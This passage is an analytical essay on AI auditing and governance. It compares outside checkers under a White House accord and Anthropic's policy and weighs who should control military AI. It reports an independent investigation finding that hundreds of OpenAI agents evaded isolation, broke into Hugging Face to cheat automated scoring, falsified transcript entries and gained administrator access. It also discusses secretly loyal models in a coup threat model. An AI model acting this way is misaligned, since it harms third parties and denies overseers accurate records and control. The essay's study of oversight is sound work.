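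The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Under the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors' reports go to the board committee. An auditor who finds a serious weakness can therefore tell the directors but cannot stop a release.

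Under the timetable the companies agreed to in December, the first auditors may start work before there is a complete set of controls to audit. If a company later falsely claimed to have an independent audit, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive.

Anthropic's own policy gives outside reviewers more access than the accord guarantees, but it requires a full review only when two conditions are both met: a model crosses the company's research threshold, and the company has removed so much from the public risk report that readers can't judge it. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to ask for a review.

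| Outside checker | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Whatever it and the company agree | The accord provides for reports to a board committee | Nothing |
| Reviewer under Anthropic's policy | The risk report, with only legally necessary redactions | Its findings and criticisms, without confidential details | Nothing |
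| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | Records and staff that OpenAI made available | A report that OpenAI could redact | Nothing |

Embedded evaluators would work continuously inside a developer instead of arriving after an incident. Amodei proposed them in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The value of these pledges depends on whether the evaluators can read monitoring alerts as they arrive and warn anyone outside the company.

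American bank regulators keep examiners, backed by legal powers, inside the largest banks, but even this oversight can fail. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator without legal powers would have even less influence over an AI developer that ignored a warning.

Illinois legislators have tried to make auditing more dependable with SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly schedule suits audits of a company's procedures better than audits of each new model.

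California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, instead offered developers an incentive to seek certification. The state attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damaged property. But developers would also have a reason to choose the least demanding certifier, and a person hurt by a badly certified model might then find it harder to win compensation. California's AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report misconduct by auditors, and limits on their taking jobs with companies they had audited.

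### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Later that month METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's findings, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. METR then tried out a form of independent investigation, after OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the break-in.

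According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI first planned to host the investigators at its offices for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

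At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor who can run a check like this depends less on the company's word.

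The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test in which many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI initially reported that they broke in to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could cheat it. Locking up the solutions would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

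Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had tampered with it. Agents had created false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious. Agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems by 19 July, the day before the company copied the messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages significantly but could not rule it out.

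The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They also had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, to analyse it. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

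OpenAI also limited the investigators to examining what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July and why, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

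A regulator would probably have started with those questions. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI (2026) says it worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. But METR's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

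### Who pays, who appoints and who is liable?

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

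The researchers worried that if their report was too uncomfortable for OpenAI, other developers might not invite researchers in after the next incident. They say this concern affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. The first reader is right about the terms of the investigation, but the report is still useful because the investigators published a finding that corrected OpenAI's first account, and outsiders learned which questions no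 independent party had answered.

Financial auditing shows that an audit can have value even when the audited company pays for it, but that the payment can also distort the audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring independent directors at listed companies to hire and oversee the auditor, banning auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and creating a regulator to inspect audit firms.

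The White House Accord copies the committee of independent directors but not the regulator. Anthropic's policy has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Its reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. About once a year, the company also commissions a review of whether it followed its main procedures. That review could confirm that the company followed them without assessing whether the decision to release a model was sensible.

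A financial auditor has two further advantages. American law makes it illegal for a listed company's directors to mislead its auditor, and accounting standards define what correct accounts look like. AI auditors have no comparable standard for deciding whether a developer's monitoring is good enough, so two competent firms could examine the same controls and disagree.

It is also unclear who could sue an AI auditor for careless work. Investors can sometimes sue an accounting firm over false accounts in a share offering. But if a developer's AI agents broke into a hospital's computers a month after an auditor approved the developer's controls, the hospital would have no contract with the auditor, and American courts often limit negligence claims by outsiders without one. Making auditors liable for every incident would probably drive them out of the business. A narrower rule could make them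 liable when they ignored evidence that a competent auditor would have followed up.

### Pressure from staff

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also shows its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Until July, it promised to show the reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic says its growth and the sensitivity of some information justified the change, but fewer people can now spot an omission.

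Staff can also try to slow a whole industry, as they did with the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title, which suggests executives had noticed the letter. But the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents gave them other reasons to call for a slower pace.

Experienced researchers are hard to replace, so their threats to resign can influence a company more than an auditor's letter. But staff do not always want more restraint. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees also own shares in their companies, so a long pause could cost them a lot of money.

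## Who should have the final word?

OpenAI's staff brought back their chief executive in 2023, although voters had given them no authority over AI. Voters also gave no such authority to executives who refuse a military use of their models, and a version of the same objection applies to officials who interpret the law in secret. The four main answers to who should have the final word are the elected government, the developer, legislatures and courts, and several bodies sharing control.

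### The elected government

The argument for giving the government the final word starts from the premise that the use of military force belongs to the whole public. Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation therefore takes part of a public decision away from voters. The America First Policy Institute makes a version of this argument, saying that decisions about war must stay with "constitutionally accountable officials" (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*).

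During the talks, Anthropic offered exceptions to its rules, for example to plan for a drone swarm or respond to a hypersonic missile, according to The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department?* Emil Michael replied that he could not predict everything the department might use AI for over the next twenty years, so no list of exceptions would be long enough. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, argues in a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that someone has to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", and that whoever does so is making military policy.

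Michael's examples make Anthropic's veto sound broader than it was at the end. According to Freedom Bunker, he told CNBC in November that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But by February, Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions and was defending only two.

The argument also depends on voters knowing what the government does. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under a law that let it obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the documents, and by then had voted in two presidential elections. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. If a government misreads the law in secret, "any lawful use" means whatever its lawyers mistakenly believe is lawful, and voters can't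 correct a mistake they don't know about. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and sides with the government against Anthropic, admits that one might have hoped the phone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's.

The government's defenders can reply that a company may also misread the law, that nobody can appeal its decision, and that a court and Congress, not a company, ended the phone programme. This is a good reply to anyone who wants developers to supervise the military. But it relies on institutions outside the executive branch. Those institutions took nine years to act, partly because a secret court that heard only from the government had repeatedly approved the programme.

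Thompson also makes a harsher argument that does not depend on elections. In January Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that controls it is building a rival to the state, and no state will tolerate one. He concludes that if Anthropic does not accept a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

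This may be right about what a powerful government would do, but that is not always what it should do. The history of nuclear weapons also suggests a third option. In 1946, after a long public argument about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, Congress passed a law that put nuclear materials under a civilian commission.

### The developer

The argument for giving the developer the final word is that sellers are ordinarily free to choose what they sell, that the people who build a model know its weaknesses best, and that they share the blame if they supply it for a use they expect to go wrong. The Daily Wire reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, has said he sympathises with a company that fears this.

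Amodei set his two limits for different reasons. He considered Claude too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, and surveillance law out of date. In his February statement, which Stratechery quotes, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the department make AI more reliable.

Amodei's first reason is much stronger than his second when it comes from a developer. Engineers routinely refuse to certify a product for conditions it cannot handle. But the second reason is a judgment about what the law ought to be, and building a model does not give anyone special authority on that.

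Ball makes a similar distinction in *Clawed*, his Hyperdimensional essay on the dispute. He writes that military suppliers often set limits, such as the countries where a satellite service may operate or the conditions in which a fighter jet is safe. Anthropic's limits felt to him more like policy than engineering, and he thinks the military probably should not accept such terms. But two administrations had accepted them. He thinks the department should have cancelled the contract and told its contractors not to agree to similar terms with their own suppliers.

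Ball defends a company's right to refuse the government without punishment. He imagines the military asking Google for every user's search history and threatening to designate the company a supply chain risk if it says no. If the government can do that, he argues, the company's property is no longer really its own. Seventeen former national security officials made a related argument to the D.C. Circuit in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to that designation.

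The strongest objection to this argument is Michael's fear that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Troops who had planned around the model might die, and a company's right to choose its customers seems a poor answer to that risk.

### Declining a sale and disabling a system

The two sides are closer on this than their public quarrel suggests, and neither defends a sudden shutdown in the texts cited here. The America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may "decline its business", but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems and keeps a "private veto" over lawful operations. According to Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Amodei promised that if the department dropped Anthropic, the company would help it move to another supplier without disrupting military operations.

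A seller's freedom to choose its customers supports declining a sale but gives little support to disabling a system that people already rely on. A surgeon may refuse to take a patient, but she can't walk out halfway through surgery because she has come to disapprove of him. The argument from accountability is strong against a developer that could end a military operation by switching off its system, because the developer would then be deciding the outcome. When a developer only declines to sell, the argument is weak, because the government can still buy elsewhere, build its own system or ask Congress for a law. Those options are worth less when only one supplier's model runs on the network, as was true of Claude in February.

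Doubts about reliability also mainly support declining, though they might justify disabling a model if its developer discovered a new and serious fault, such as a targeting model starting to mistake ambulances for army lorries. Even then, the developer should usually warn the commander first, because the commander knows what would happen if the model suddenly stopped.

Duffy points out that a company forbidden to withdraw would have no way to enforce its terms, because the only remedy OpenAI has described for a broken promise is to end the contract. This supports a right to leave after reasonable notice, which would let the military find a replacement, but not a right to leave overnight.

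The line between declining to provide a service and disabling it is not always clear. In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, guided by Elon Musk's Starlink satellite service, but they lost their connection. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off. He later corrected this, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed Starlink worked as far as Crimea and that Musk had refused a request to extend it. By the corrected account, Musk had declined to provide coverage, but the drones stopped just as they would have if he had cut it off.

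The key question is whether the customer knew about the limit before relying on the service. If the Pentagon tests a model and finds that it won't select targets by itself, officers can plan around that, and the refusal is part of what the Pentagon chose to buy. An unexpected refusal can do as much damage in a battle as a shutdown, even if the developer never meant to interfere.

Michael's fear of a shutdown also applies less to Anthropic than to some of its rivals, because Anthropic cannot turn off its models on the classified network. The Daily Wire quotes Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, as saying of misuse, "We catch them. We turn it off," but he was talking about Russia, China and North Korea. OpenAI controls access to the models it runs for the department, so it could interrupt an operation much more easily, though it has less reason to do so because it has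 agreed to let the department use them for all lawful purposes.

### Legislatures and courts

Advocates of public law start from the principle that nobody should judge their own case. An agency that interprets the limits on its own surveillance breaks this principle, and so does a company that writes and enforces its own usage policy. A legislature can write a rule in public, and an independent court can decide whether someone broke it.

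Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, argued in *The mirage of AI deregulation* (2026) that the Trump administration was not really deregulating AI. She made this argument in January, before the Anthropic dispute became public. According to Axios, she listed trade restrictions, immigration controls, government stakes in private firms and the redirection of research funding as forms of state intervention. If she is right, the executive branch is already making AI policy, but often in forms that the public cannot debate beforehand or easily challenge afterwards.

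Duffy criticizes the contracts on similar grounds, because "some men in a room" had set their terms and could change them when the politics changed. Castro adds that government pressure can lead companies to weaken their safeguards to stay eligible for contracts, or to leave the federal market. He wants Congress to set the boundaries, the Pentagon to publish detailed doctrine on human control, and companies and civil society to take part regularly in the discussion.

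Even people on the government's side of the dispute say they would accept new laws. Thompson wants laws on AI surveillance, and Michael said, "If Congress wants to act, great." This commits them to little while Congress does nothing. Four senators sent Anthropic and the Pentagon a letter in February urging them to keep talking, shortly before the talks ended. Ball writes that the idea of "passing a law" is "increasingly a joke", so people who want a result within a few years look for another method.

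When Congress has not set limits on military use, the limits depend on the contract. An "any lawful use" clause allows the military to do whatever Congress has not forbidden, while a contract that includes the developer's usage policy keeps the developer's bans in place until the parties change them. Waiting for Congress therefore leaves the decision to whichever party has more bargaining power at the time.

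A legislature can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what happens if it doesn't act. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to stop using forces in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves. Congress could similarly forbid agencies to use AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data unless it votes every two years to allow the practice. If Congress did nothing, the programme would end. An administration may still find a way around such rules. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the 60 days by arguing that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities". Congress also has to act once to create the rule, which is the step it has found hardest.

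Courts can act without a new law, but only when someone brings a case, and they are slow. By late November the D.C. Circuit had still not said whether all its judges would reconsider the March designation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

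A legislature can also pass a bad law. If Congress voted to allow mass surveillance of Americans, that would settle whether the government could do it, but not whether a particular company had to help.

### Divided control

All three arguments so far would give the final word to a single decision-maker. In the 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why this could be dangerous with very capable AI. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

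Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI developer could train models to be secretly loyal to that person, and the models might pass every test before an army deployed them. Or a few people could keep the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design and planning for themselves. On this argument, no president, general or chief executive should direct the most capable systems alone, because nobody can know in advance which leader will abuse such power. The researchers recommend rules against such misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, shared access to the best models among several institutions, and more than one supplier for critical military systems.

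The paper is about AI systems more capable than today's, and nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way. Its first premise, that a leader's need for human help protects the public, has good historical support. The second, that AI could replace enough of the people whose help a leader needs, is a forecast. But if a government waited for proof, AI might already have replaced the people who could have refused to help.

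This argument counts against giving either side in the Anthropic dispute the final word. It supports Thompson's worry about a private company with the power of a state, but giving that power to one president would not remove the danger. Thompson writes that a world with only closed models would give their owners "unimaginable power", so he favours open ones. In Hyperdimensional, Ball warns against assuming that democratic control and government control are the same.

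The risk of concentrated power is also a reason to protect developers' right to refuse to supply the government. A president who wanted an AI system for an illegal purpose would then have to persuade one of several developers, and its staff, to provide it. But this risk does not justify giving one developer a secret switch to shut down a military system, because the chief executive who controlled the switch could be the person planning a coup. If anyone should be able to shut down such a system, this argument suggests that at least two independent bodies should have to agree.

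The obvious weakness of divided control is delay. Suppose that any one body has a 90% chance of approving a proper request in time and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one. If three such bodies make their decisions independently, the results depend heavily on how many must agree:

| Hypothetical rule | Proper request approved in time | Abusive request approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 10% |
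| All three must agree | 73% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three must agree | 97% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates abuse but blocks or delays more than a quarter of proper requests. Requiring any two to agree allows less abuse than a single decision-maker and holds up fewer proper requests, because one corrupt, stubborn or absent official can't decide the outcome alone. These figures assume the bodies are independent. If one president can dismiss the heads of all three, they may all yield to the same pressure, leaving the public hardly safer than with a single decision-maker.

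Even two officials may be too slow when a missile is four minutes away. But few decisions about AI are that urgent, and those that are could be handled like emergency wiretaps. The US attorney general can approve a foreign intelligence wiretap immediately in an emergency, but must apply to the surveillance court within seven days. If the court refuses, the wiretap must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence. Under a similar rule, a commander could use a model to defend a ship at once and explain the decision afterwards, but an agency that wants to profile 100,000 citizens would have time to seek approval first.

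Reviewing actions afterwards works badly when they are fast and irreversible, such as a cyberattack that shuts down another country's power grid. For those, the bodies that share control would have to agree beforehand on which tools a commander may have and which targets she may attack. She could then act within those limits without waiting for approval.
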